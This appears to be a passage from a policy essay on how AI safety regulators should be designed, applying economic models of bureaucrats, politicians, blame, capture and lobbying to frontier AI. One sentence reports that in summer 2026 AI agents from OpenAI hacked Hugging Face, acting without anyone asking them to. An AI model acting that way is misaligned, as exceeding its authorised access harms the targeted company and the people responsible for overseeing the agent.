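In the model, slackers never invest in expertise, because it doesn't raise their pay. Zealots may invest, because expertise earns them discretion, which they can use to bend policy towards their own views. The model has two kinds of outcome. In a "regime of clerkship", officials have no discretion, gain no expertise and leave. In "politicized competence", all the zealots and none of the slackers become experts and try to stay. Neither outcome produces neutral experts who faithfully carry out the legislature's wishes.

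On this account, a legislature that wants expert officials has to accept some mission bias, and it will not always be willing to. Gailmard and Patty show that clerkship results if officials' and legislators' views are too far apart, if expertise is too hard to acquire, if government pay is too far below what officials could earn elsewhere, or if jobs are too insecure. Job security matters because few people will spend years learning about a policy if they expect to lose their influence over it. This favours an independent regulator over a department whose experts may lose their jobs with each change of government.

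AI fits the model imperfectly, because developers also want people who can test frontier models. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) find that an agency needs quite different personnel policies to sort slackers from zealots when its staff's expertise is valuable in the private sector. An AI regulator may easily recruit people who want to learn the subject but struggle to keep them. Those who turn down much better salaries to stay will probably be those who care most about the mission, so the agency could become more zealous over time.

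A narrow mission can also make officials work harder if they want to look competent to future employers. Outsiders judge officials by their results, which are hard to interpret when an agency has several missions. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1998) finds that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when outsiders are unsure which ones the agency is pursuing. Agencies with several missions therefore receive less autonomy, which helps explain why independence and narrow mandates often go together.

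Zealous officials can be sympathetic or hostile to their clients, and this affects how hard they work. In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (Prendergast, 2007), the efficient bureaucrat is sometimes more sympathetic to clients than the employer is, and sometimes more hostile. An earlier draft with the same title (2004) explains this by whether clients want an accurate decision. Heart patients want surgery only if they need it, so a sympathetic doctor diagnoses them carefully. Tax cheats don't want an accurate inspector, so an inspector who sympathised with them would have little reason to investigate well.

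For an AI developer seeking approval, the gain from a more accurate regulator is proportional to

gₛ(1 − rₛ) − g_d(1 − r_d).

Here gₛ is the developer's gain when the regulator approves a safe model, and g_d is its gain when the regulator approves a dangerous one. The chance that someone corrects a wrongful refusal is rₛ, and the chance that someone corrects a wrongful approval is r_d. Developers know their models well and complain when a regulator refuses them, so rₛ is probably higher than r_d.

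Suppose a developer gains 1 from any approval, complaints reverse 60% of wrongful refusals, and the regulator catches only 10% of wrongful approvals. The developer's expected net loss from one error of each kind is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so it prefers a careless regulator, and officials who are suspicious of developers will test more thoroughly than officials who like them. But if lawsuits and lost customers cut the developer's gain from releasing a dangerous model to 0.3, the net loss is 0.4 − 0.27 = 0.13, and officials who like developers will test more thoroughly. The case for a hostile AI regulator is therefore weaker where developers have to pay for the damage their models do.

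According to the 2004 draft, a government also may not get the kind of bias it wants. If candidates' views vary widely and employers can't observe them, the job attracts both the people the government most wants and the people it least wants, while moderates stay away. A safety agency might end up with some staff determined to prevent disasters and others who joined to stop it from obstructing the industry. Higher salaries would not necessarily help, because they also attract people who care only about the money.

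### What a mandate leaves out

Zealous staff are one source of drift, and the mandate itself can be another. In the testing example, suppose that each day of delay costs the public 4 units of lost benefits, such as software flaws that hospitals could have repaired. Let m be the right number of days and t the number the agency requires. If the expected harm from the model is ½(m + 4 − t)², the total cost to the public is

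½(m + 4 − t)² + 4t,

which is lowest when t = m. An agency with a duty only to prevent harm ignores the second term and chooses t = m + 4. This is the agency that always adds 4 days and does worse than the uninformed politician.

If the law made the agency give lost benefits a weight of w, it would choose t = m + 4(1 − w). A weight of one half would be enough to make it add only 2 days, and an agency that adds 2 days does much better than the politician. A safety regulator can therefore strongly favour its mission and still be useful, but if it gives other goals no weight, the harm can exceed the benefit of its expertise.

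A duty to consider benefits gives the agency a second mission, which weakens its staff's incentives if Dewatripont and colleagues are right. It also gives developers an argument against every refusal. A cap on strictness avoids both problems but limits only the most excessive demands. In the example, the capped agency still demands 11 days of testing for models that need 7.

### Who gets the blame

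Regulators may lean towards strictness even without a narrow mandate, because they get more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a useful one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) makes this argument about the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. FEE uses the term "invisible graveyard" for the patients who die because the agency delayed a good drug.

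If this asymmetry dominated the FDA's judgement, its standards would be too strict across the board. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015; later version by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) tested those standards by examining the threshold that a drug has to pass in a clinical trial. By convention, a drug with no effect should have at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Approving such a drug is a Type I error, while rejecting one that works is a Type II error. A stricter threshold makes Type I errors less likely and Type II errors more likely.

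*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* uses US data on the burden of different diseases to estimate how much harm each error would do, then calculates the threshold with the lowest expected harm. It puts the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 27.9%, more than ten times the standard 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it puts the best threshold below 2.5%, so the standard one is too lenient.

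A threshold as high as 27.9% can make sense because it rejects far fewer effective drugs. In a trial large enough to give an effective drug an 80% chance of passing at the usual threshold, raising the threshold to 27.9% would increase that chance to almost 99%. It would also let through about 28 in every 100 useless drugs, up from 2 or 3. That can be a good trade-off for patients who have no other treatment and will probably die soon, but it is a poor one for patients who could live for years without the drug.

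Fear of blame can't explain this pattern by itself, because it would make the FDA too strict for prostate cancer as well. A simpler explanation is that the FDA applies one statistical convention to diseases that need very different ones. But the study doesn't show that the agency is unbiased on average. It compares that convention with a calculated ideal, which depends on how one values the two kinds of harm, and it doesn't examine individual approvals.

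The convention has lasted. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) covers trials that combine new results with earlier evidence, and the first design approach it proposes is still "Calibration to Type I Error Rate".

The FDA is also part of a government department, and the president can dismiss its commissioner, so asymmetric blame is a problem for politically controlled regulators as well as independent ones. Officials who are hard to dismiss have less to fear from a scandal, which might make them bolder, but an agency whose only purpose is safety has more of its reputation at stake when something goes wrong.

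An AI regulator that applied one standard to every model could err in both directions, as the FDA does. It might be too strict with a model that hospitals urgently needed during a wave of cyberattacks, and too lenient with one that offered little new benefit but made attacks easier. But the asymmetry of blame may be weaker for AI than for drugs. Patients rarely know which unapproved drug would have saved them, whereas Anthropic's customers knew what they had lost when the company shut off Fable 5. Delays before a model's release are harder for the public to see, so the pressure towards strictness is probably greater at that stage.

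### Can AI safety be a target like inflation?

A narrow mandate is easier to defend when outsiders can check whether the regulator is fulfilling it. A central bank's critics can compare inflation with its target every month, and no single company can do much to change the figure. Outsiders can't check a regulator of catastrophic AI risk this way. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% under a good regulator and 2% under a bad one, the chance of avoiding one for ten years is about 90% under the good regulator and 82% under the bad one. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that a country had the good regulator, even though the bad one doubles the yearly risk.

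Other industries estimate the probability of rare disasters from smaller failures. Nuclear engineers, for example, use failure rates for pumps, valves and power supplies to estimate how often a reactor's core will be damaged. Developers of frontier AI have no comparable model of how small failures combine into a catastrophe. Legislators could set a target for something they can measure, such as how often a model helps testers plan a cyberattack, but they would have to assume that the test result reflects the risk of a catastrophe.

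Companies could weaken that link by gaming the measure. If a regulator published 100 dangerous requests and required models to refuse 95 of them, a developer could train its model to refuse those particular requests but leave it just as helpful to an attacker who worded them differently. The regulator could make gaming harder by keeping the tests secret and changing them often, but outsiders would then find it harder to compare results from year to year.

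Officials have the strongest incentives when outsiders know what the agency is trying to achieve and can see whether it has succeeded, which is an argument for narrow missions. In AI safety, however, the goals that outsiders can check most easily are also the easiest to game. A duty to "prevent catastrophic harm" is hard to game because it is vague, but for the same reason people could disagree for years about whether the agency was meeting it. A safety mandate can therefore be narrow in law and still leave outsiders with little way to judge the regulator's performance.

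### What supervisors could see

A regulator could examine how developers work instead of relying on a few test scores. The legal researcher Peter Wills proposes this in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). He defines supervision as the power to gather private information combined with the discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors already work this way.

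Under Wills's proposal, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer accepted supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could also read internal risk assessments, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one company to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

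Supervisors could learn things that a test before release can miss, such as a jump in capabilities that a company had not announced, how it was using unreleased models in its own work, and whether a safety team had objected to a decision and what happened next. Supervision would also be harder to game because a company could not be sure in advance which documents or employees supervisors would ask for. But companies would still supply much of the evidence and could try to influence what supervisors noticed.

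In the testing example, access to this kind of information determines whether the agency is useful or harmful. An agency that adds 2 days but knows no more than the politician would demand 12 days for every model. Its average loss would be 9 + 4 = 13, compared with the politician's 9. If it can tell the two kinds of model apart, its loss falls to 4. A safety mission without good information is the worst combination, because the agency's bias harms the public and no expertise offsets it.

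But supervision gives zealous officials more room to follow their own views. Wills accepts that supervisors might use their powers too vigorously and impede useful innovations, or become too deferential to the companies they oversee. He also warns that their decisions could be arbitrary, that companies may not know how to comply, and that hackers could target the secrets supervisors collect. In his full paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he would allow supervision only where it could achieve a goal that no other kind of regulation can, and where that goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. He believes frontier AI meets these conditions.

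The case for wide powers to gather information is stronger than the case for wide discretion to act on it. Wills presents the two together, but legislators could give supervisors broad access to developers while limiting how long they may delay a model on their own. A longer delay might require a court or a minister to agree. The agency with a 13-day cap in the testing example works this way. It uses what it knows about the safer models and can't delay the riskier ones for too long, though the cap would have to allow a long enough delay for a model more dangerous than any legislators had foreseen.

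## How elections affect safety decisions

The politicians in the last two sections had reasonable goals. Some could not keep a promise and others knew less than their agencies, but none was thinking about the next election. Real politicians usually think about re-election, while officials think about their careers. The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini compared these two motives to work out which decisions a society should give to politicians and which to officials.

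### Re-election and reputation

Alesina and Tabellini (2004), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, treat the result of a policy, y, as the sum of the decision-maker's ability, θ (theta), and effort, a:

y = θ + a

In the model, ability varies from person to person, with mean θ̄ and standard deviation σθ, and nobody, including the decision-maker, knows the decision-maker's ability in advance. Outsiders see the result but can't tell how much of it came from effort. Effort places a burden C(a) on the decision-maker, and each extra unit adds more to that burden than the last. Resisting the temptation to use an office for private gain also counts as effort.

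An official wants to look able to people who might offer a promotion or another job. These people expect a certain amount of effort, aᵉ, and credit the rest of the result to ability, so their estimate of ability is y − aᵉ. One more unit of effort raises that estimate by one unit. The official therefore works until the next unit of effort would cost as much as it gains:

C′(a) = 1

The official fools nobody, because outsiders predict the effort correctly, but an official who stopped trying would look incompetent.

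A politician wants to be re-elected. Voters compare the politician with an opponent of average ability who would work equally hard, so they re-elect anyone whose result is at least θ̄ + aᵉ. Doing much better than that brings no extra reward. Effort helps only by making it likelier that the result clears the threshold, and the size of this effect is the height of the bell curve of ability at its centre:

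C′(a) = 1 / (σθ√(2π))

If the cost of effort is a²/2, then C′(a) is a, so the right-hand side of each equation is the amount of effort. The official's effort is 1, while the politician's is about 0.40 if σθ is 1 and 1.33 if σθ is 0.3. When ability varies widely, the election result depends mostly on ability, so working harder does little to improve a politician's chances.

Luck can also affect the result. If luck has a standard deviation of σε, the official's effort falls to σθ² / (σθ² + σε²), and √(σθ² + σε²) replaces σθ in the politician's formula.

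| Spread of ability (σθ) | Spread of luck (σε) | Official's effort | Politician's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

These figures depend on how much a politician values winning, which the model sets at 1, so they are a better guide to how effort changes than to who works harder. Alesina and Tabellini note that luck weakens both incentives and don't count it as an argument for either side. But in this example, the official's effort falls faster and ends up below the politician's.

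In the wider model, voters do better with an official when the task needs unusual skill, its goal is clear in advance and unlikely to change, and politicians are tempted to break promises or favour the short term. An official is also better when a small group has a great deal at stake and the courts can prevent bribery. Voters do better with a politician when their own priorities may change, or when a good policy requires bargaining and compensation. These results assume that a law can't specify in advance what an official should do in every situation.

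### Applying the criteria to frontier AI

Few people have the skills to test a frontier model, and most voters couldn't tell a good test from a bad one. These are reasons to prefer an independent official, because professional peers can judge technical work better than voters can. But peers need evidence of how good a regulator is, and even a decade without a catastrophe provides little. AI safety may therefore be closer to the last row of the table than to the second. A regulator that published its tests and its reasons would give its peers more evidence.

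Independent regulators also have more reason than elected politicians to consider long-term risks. Their officials often serve for longer than an electoral cycle, and blame for a short-sighted decision can follow them into their next job, whereas voters may have forgotten a politician's decision by the next election. How much this matters depends on how soon AI could do serious harm. A politician who faces voters in two years has good reason to worry about a cyberattack that might come within months, but less reason to worry about a danger five years away.

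An official can reduce short-termism without making the decision. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of the European Commission, which cannot control national budgets but draws voters' attention to excessive deficits. An AI watchdog could publish its assessment of a model before ministers decide whether to allow its release. This would work less well for cyber capabilities, because publishing the details might help attackers.

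A few companies have enormous sums at stake in AI, which is a third point in favour of independence. In the model, an interest group can offer an illegal bribe to either kind of decision-maker, but only the politician can accept campaign contributions, which lower the standard that voters demand. Suppose the group gains 1 + γ from each unit of effort that the decision-maker puts into helping it. If even the first unit of money lowers the voters' standard by less than 1/(1 + γ), the group gives nothing and the politician works for the voters. For a group that gains 4 per unit of effort, this threshold is only 0.25, so contributions can be worthwhile even if they sway few voters. If contributions are effective enough, the politician works only for the group.

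Alesina and Tabellini add that companies may influence officials by offering them well-paid jobs later, which weakens the case for independence. Money also doesn't always sway voters. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), the well-funded political groups that supported the AI industry struggled to turn their spending into victories in the November elections.

The test of stable public preferences is harder to apply. In the model, voters will eventually care about one of two goals, but they have to give the official a mission before they know which. They choose the more likely goal, and the official works only on that. A politician can wait until voters know what they want. If voters don't mind risk, the official does better only if the probability of the chosen goal times the official's effort is greater than the politician's effort. If the official's effort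 is 1 and the politician's is 0.8, voters would have to be more than 80% sure of their future priorities to prefer the official. If they dislike risk, they would have to be even more sure.

Surveys suggest that people in different countries have similar priorities for AI. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 adults in seven countries to choose from pairs of invented regulatory proposals. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as those on the other two questions. It appeared for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, and in every country except China, where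 it was too small to be statistically significant.

The survey shows agreement across countries, but it can't show whether opinions are stable over time because it was conducted only once, in December 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinions to change as people experience AI's effects. They compare AI with nuclear power, where major events have strongly affected what people want from regulation. The survey also had no questions about releases of frontier models. Voters may well continue to want safety in general, but their view of how much delay is worth accepting is much less certain to last.

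The dangers of AI may change even if values don't. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. An agency whose only duty was to stop people misusing AI might have had no authority to examine a model that acted without anyone asking it to. The need to adapt to new dangers favours political control, but Alesina and Tabellini suggest a compromise that amounts to instrument independence, in which politicians set the agency's mission and revise it when necessary, while the agency decides how to carry it out.

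Frequent revisions can make rules less predictable, however. In the United States, a council of financial regulators decides which institutions matter enough to the financial system to need stricter supervision. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) notes that the council tightened its process in 2023 and proposed in 2026 to undo part of the change. Mehta sees this as evidence that political cycles affect even mature systems. An AI developer planning several years of safety work would struggle to prepare for rules that changed this often.

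The need to compensate losers is another reason to favour politicians. In the model, work that benefits one group of voters can harm another. An official told to maximize the total benefit takes the harm into account but pays the losers nothing, while a politician who needs votes from both groups arranges for the winners to compensate the losers. However, the politician makes less effort, because one who does one task well may still lose the election over the other.

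A safety regulator could order hospitals to wait for a powerful model, but it probably couldn't pay them to hire more security staff in the meantime. A legislature could do both. Compensation matters even more for the wider effects of AI, such as job losses and higher electricity bills near data centres.

The criteria therefore support having an independent body judge how dangerous a model is, and leaving politicians to decide how much danger the public should accept and who should pay to reduce it.

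### Pandering, favouritism and retaliation

Following public opinion serves voters well if they know what is best for them, but politicians sometimes have information that voters lack. *The Politician and the Judge* (Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, 2004) studies pandering, which means choosing a popular policy while knowing that another would be better.

Suppose most voters want the government to delay a new model. A politician has seen secret tests and knows that releasing it would be better. Voters won't find out who was right until after the election, and they will vote out a politician who approves the release. Let G be the politician's satisfaction from doing the right thing and R the value of another term in office. Approving the release brings G now. Delaying it brings another term, in which the politician can enjoy office and do the right thing, and is therefore worth G + R. The politician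 counts benefits in that later term at a fraction, δ, of their full value, and so panders if

δ(G + R) > G.

If G and R are both 1 and δ is 0.8, pandering is worth 1.6 and doing the right thing is worth 1. If holding office had no value, pandering would be worth only 0.8, so the politician would approve the release.

Officials who don't face re-election have no reason to pander, but voters can't remove them if their values turn out to be wrong. Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected decision-makers are most useful when the public is poorly informed, when good information is hard to get, and when it takes a long time to learn whether a decision was right. This description fits decisions about catastrophic AI risk well, but it fits everyday problems less well because users notice within days if a new safeguard blocks harmless requests.

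Pandering makes policy too lenient if voters want fast releases and too strict if they fear AI, so the usual electoral bias towards leniency could reverse. Texas may offer an example. Its governor, Greg Abbott, had predicted that the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". After public opinion turned against data centres, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new ones, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. An advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some permits. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only", and she beat him in November. Abbott was pandering only if he still believed that the data centres were good for Texas, since he would have acted the same way if voters had persuaded him.

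Electoral incentives can also lead a politician to treat similar companies differently. In one of Alesina and Tabellini's examples, a politician must divide a fixed benefit among three voters and needs two of their votes to win. The politician splits the benefit equally between two voters and gives the third nothing. Companies don't vote, but they can offer money, jobs and good publicity, so a politician who controls AI releases has a reason to help friendly companies and little reason to be fair to the others.

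The same power allows a politician to punish critics. If each day of delay costs a developer $5 million, and an official who works for the president can add 20 days without giving a convincing reason, criticizing the president could cost the developer $100 million. The president may never need to carry out the threat, because a developer that fears it will stay quiet. Retaliation is therefore hard to detect in a record of decisions. Members of an independent regulator may also hold grudges, but they don't need the president's goodwill to keep their jobs, and punishing the president's critics wins them no votes.

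In November 2026, a dispute over who should run the chipmaker Nvidia showed how far a president may go to help a business leader. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had built a close relationship with President Trump. He resigned on 12 November during a scandal that involved national security concerns. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring him back, but it reinstated him within a week, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors to do so, Lau and colleagues report. The episode makes it harder to dismiss the risk that the administration favours some companies when it reviews their models, though it doesn't show that this happens, because it did not involve a safety decision.

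Ordinary civil servants offer some protection against retaliation, even in a department the president controls. In *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, Peterson (2026) imagines a leader who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. The leader would need many officials to bend the rules in the same direction and give consistent reasons, and any of them might refuse or tell a journalist. If the agency used a language model to review cases, the leader's allies could revise a case until it passed the model's checks. Peterson's argument rests on a theoretical model, not a documented example.

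### Why politicians keep some decisions and hand over others

*Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2005) explains why politicians often don't create independent regulators even where voters would benefit. In the paper's basic model, voters judge politicians only on the tasks they have kept, and adjust their expectations to match, so an incumbent has a 50% chance of re-election whichever tasks they delegate. Politicians therefore keep the tasks that bring them private benefits and delegate those that are mostly hard work.

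Delegating a task can affect a politician's chances of re-election through campaign contributions and risk. Politicians who oversee a rich industry can collect campaign money from it, so they prefer to keep that task. They would rather delegate tasks that depend heavily on luck. Voters who dislike risk prefer an incumbent whose ability they know to an opponent whose ability they don't, and incumbents can show their ability more clearly through tasks that depend less on luck. Delegating a risky task also shifts the blame to an official if it goes wrong. But less risky tasks leave politicians less room to be lazy or profit from office, so some may keep the risky ones anyway.

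Frontier AI is both risky and lucrative, which gives politicians reasons to delegate it and reasons to keep it. In their 2004 paper, Alesina and Tabellini predict that politicians will try to keep the final say while officials carry out the work. The bills in Congress resemble this arrangement. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would have independent organizations assess developers, but the Commerce Secretary would decide whether to suspend a company's work, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

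Politicians can't easily avoid blame under such an arrangement. Alesina and Tabellini argue that shifting blame works only if delegation is complete, because voters will still hold politicians responsible for decisions they could have changed. A government that wanted to escape blame for an AI disaster would have to give up its power over releases, along with any favours it could obtain by using that power. It might be more willing to do so if it thought a disaster was likely, or if money from AI companies no longer helped it win elections.

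### Evidence from utilities and banks

Some US states elect the commissioners who regulate electricity prices, while in others politicians appoint them. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate compared the two systems in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), using data on the same states over many years, and found lower electricity prices in states with elected regulators. Their explanation is that voters consider many issues when choosing a governor, so a governor can appoint a regulator who favours the industry without losing many votes. Candidates for the commission have to compete on electricity prices.

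Lower prices are good for consumers only if companies still invest enough. Alesina and Tabellini think the lower prices probably came at the expense of investment, which would be a case of the hold-up problem and evidence of short-termism. A governor may also have a good deal of influence over an appointed commission, so the comparison isn't quite one between politicians and independent regulators.

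Elections may also make regulators work harder. Since 1982, some US states have used incentive rules, which loosen the link between a company's prices and its costs so that it gains from becoming more efficient. By 2001, such rules had applied to 41 of the 144 major investor-owned power companies. Guerriero (2008), in *The political economy of incentive regulation*, found them more often in states that elected their regulators and judges. This fits his model, in which elected supervisors put more effort into learning a company's true costs. But household prices were higher under the incentive rules. Guerriero suggests that the rules ended the practice of keeping household bills low at businesses' expense. Elections may have encouraged a reform that was unpopular with many voters, although states that elect regulators may also differ in ways that the data didn't capture.

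Craig Brown and Serdar Dinç's *The Politics of Bank Failures* (2005) provides more direct evidence that governments time decisions around elections. They studied large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. The pattern remained after they accounted for the condition of the economy and of each bank, and for lasting differences between countries.

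Closing a bank is similar to withdrawing a dangerous AI model, because customers notice the disruption immediately but may never notice the harm the government prevented. The study is therefore good evidence that politicians may postpone an unpopular safety measure until after a vote. It is weaker evidence about the size of the effect in countries with stronger legal systems. Restricting AI may also be popular, which would give politicians a reason to act before the election.

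Appointed officials have their own incentives to avoid trouble. In *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, Clare Leaver (2009) argues that regulators who worry about their reputations are too generous to the companies they regulate. A company will complain if a regulator is wrongly harsh, which exposes the mistake, but will keep quiet if the regulator is wrongly generous. Shorter terms give regulators more reason to worry about their next job, and Leaver found that US electricity commissions whose members served shorter terms reviewed prices less often and allowed higher prices.

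The same imbalance in complaints is likely with AI, so an independent regulator could be too lenient even if it took no money and faced no election. Fear of a scandal over a harmful product would push it to be stricter. Developers' complaints probably have more influence on routine decisions, because they arrive immediately. Fear of a scandal is likely to matter more when a model is obviously dangerous. Longer terms would reduce the pressure to please developers but would also make it harder for voters to influence a regulator whose values they did not share.

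### What voters wanted from the 2026 midterms

Defenders of political oversight can reply that elections are how the public's values reach the government. Experts can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance is acceptable. Lundgren and Tallberg give this argument some support by finding that people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than other people. A regulator would probably recruit many of its staff from this group. If the public is more afraid of AI than the experts are, elections could correct a bias towards leniency. However, a safety agency may attract unusually cautious experts.

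Before the November 2026 midterms, electoral pressure had produced little legislation. Members of Congress had introduced or announced several bills, including one to require a way to shut down dangerous systems and one to ban "superintelligence". In mid-September, the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress shouldn't rush AI legislation, WLRN reports. The House had one week left before its election break. Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the vote was essentially gone.

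News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that by late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a relatively toothless one to control electricity costs. This roughly fits the theory that politicians are short-sighted, because voters pay electricity bills every month but have never experienced an AI catastrophe. But Congress often passes little before an election, so the delay alone doesn't show that politicians were avoiding the issue.

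The Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to the count Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December. Nazzaro and Frazin report that in the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and three-quarters said they would oppose a new one in their community. Voters also sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures on restricting data centres, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*.

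These results show strong opposition to data centres but give less evidence of voters' views on dangerous models. Candidates from both parties had talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026). Voters were still more concerned about the economy and corruption than about data centres. A winning candidate could therefore satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about dangerous models.

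Congress has made the most progress on electricity since the election. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill still needed a final vote.

Work on safety has also picked up. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is revising the FRONTIER Act to require more incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them,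 according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026).

The election did not give the Democrats enough votes to pass a law alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. According to National Law Review, many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election. Until Congress passes a law, the president keeps the powers over AI that he had before the vote, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out. Voters have given Congress a reason to act on AI, but the president was not on the ballot, and the officials who oversee frontier models still answer to him.

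## How AI companies can influence each kind of overseer

AI companies have money, jobs and technical knowledge that politicians and officials want, so both politicians and independent agencies are open to capture. Companies tend to influence the two in different ways.

### When silence pays

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as something an industry buys from politicians. The industry might want a subsidy or a barrier against new competitors, and it can offer votes, campaign money or jobs for party workers in return. A few companies with much at stake usually organise better than millions of consumers who each lose a little, so Stigler expected the industry to win. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson applies the argument to technology and expects the largest companies to shape the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

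*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, 1991) examines how an agency can profit from withholding information. In the paper's model, a legislature pays a company to provide a service but doesn't know the company's costs. An agency sometimes finds proof that the costs are low, which it can hide but can't fabricate. If it hides the proof, the legislature pays as though the costs were high, and the company can share the extra money with the agency.

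With AI, the hidden fact would be that a model is dangerous. Suppose an official discovers a flaw that would delay a release by 20 days, and each day costs the developer $5 million. Silence is then worth $100 million to the developer, which we can call G. Rewarding an official is inefficient, because the company has to disguise the reward, perhaps as a well-paid job a few years later. If a benefit worth $1 to the official costs the company 1 + λ dollars, the company can buy silence whenever

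G / (1 + λ) > L,

where L is what the official expects to lose by staying silent. If λ is 9, the left-hand side is $10 million. If the silence has a 25% chance of coming to light, and the disgrace would cost the official $2 million, then L is only $0.5 million. The company can easily afford to pay.

Laffont and Tirole's legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for reporting what it finds, which raises L, or by reducing G, the company's gain from silence. Neither remedy works well in this example. The reward would have to be $9.5 million, and G would have to fall below $5 million, which means limiting the delay to less than a day. A better remedy is to show the evidence to more people. The company has to spend at least $5 million on each person who could report the flaw, so silence stops being worthwhile once there are more than 20 of them.

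The model also implies that interest groups have more power when they benefit from keeping the legislature ignorant. A developer with a dangerous AI model benefits in this way, while a campaign group that wants the flaw made public has no reason to bribe the agency to stay quiet. But the legislature in the model is honest, and only the agency can be bribed. Under actual political oversight, companies can try to influence the final decision-makers directly.

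### Reaching politicians

Lobbying is the most routine way AI companies influence their overseers. Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. Together they add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the total at about $7.5 million because the companies use different accounting methods. By its count, the three spent 61% more than in the same months of 2025.

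Older technology companies have spent this much for years. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. Fortune (2026) reported that six AI and technology companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, or about one for every two members of Congress. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington's lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

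Some of this lobbying targets the overseer directly. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, among others, and its lobbying topics included cybersecurity tests of its most advanced models.

Companies and their investors also spend money on elections, mostly through super PACs. These are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest pro-industry super PAC is Leading the Future, which wants faster development and a single set of national rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funding at $125 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

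By 20 October 2026, Leading the Future's network had reported spending about $34 million on races for Congress, while groups that favour stronger safeguards had spent about $39 million. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites these figures from CNBC. They are inconsistent with the complaint by Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

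The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written the RAISE Act, a bill to make AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and a committee backed by Anthropic spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 35% to 39%, even though his side spent more.

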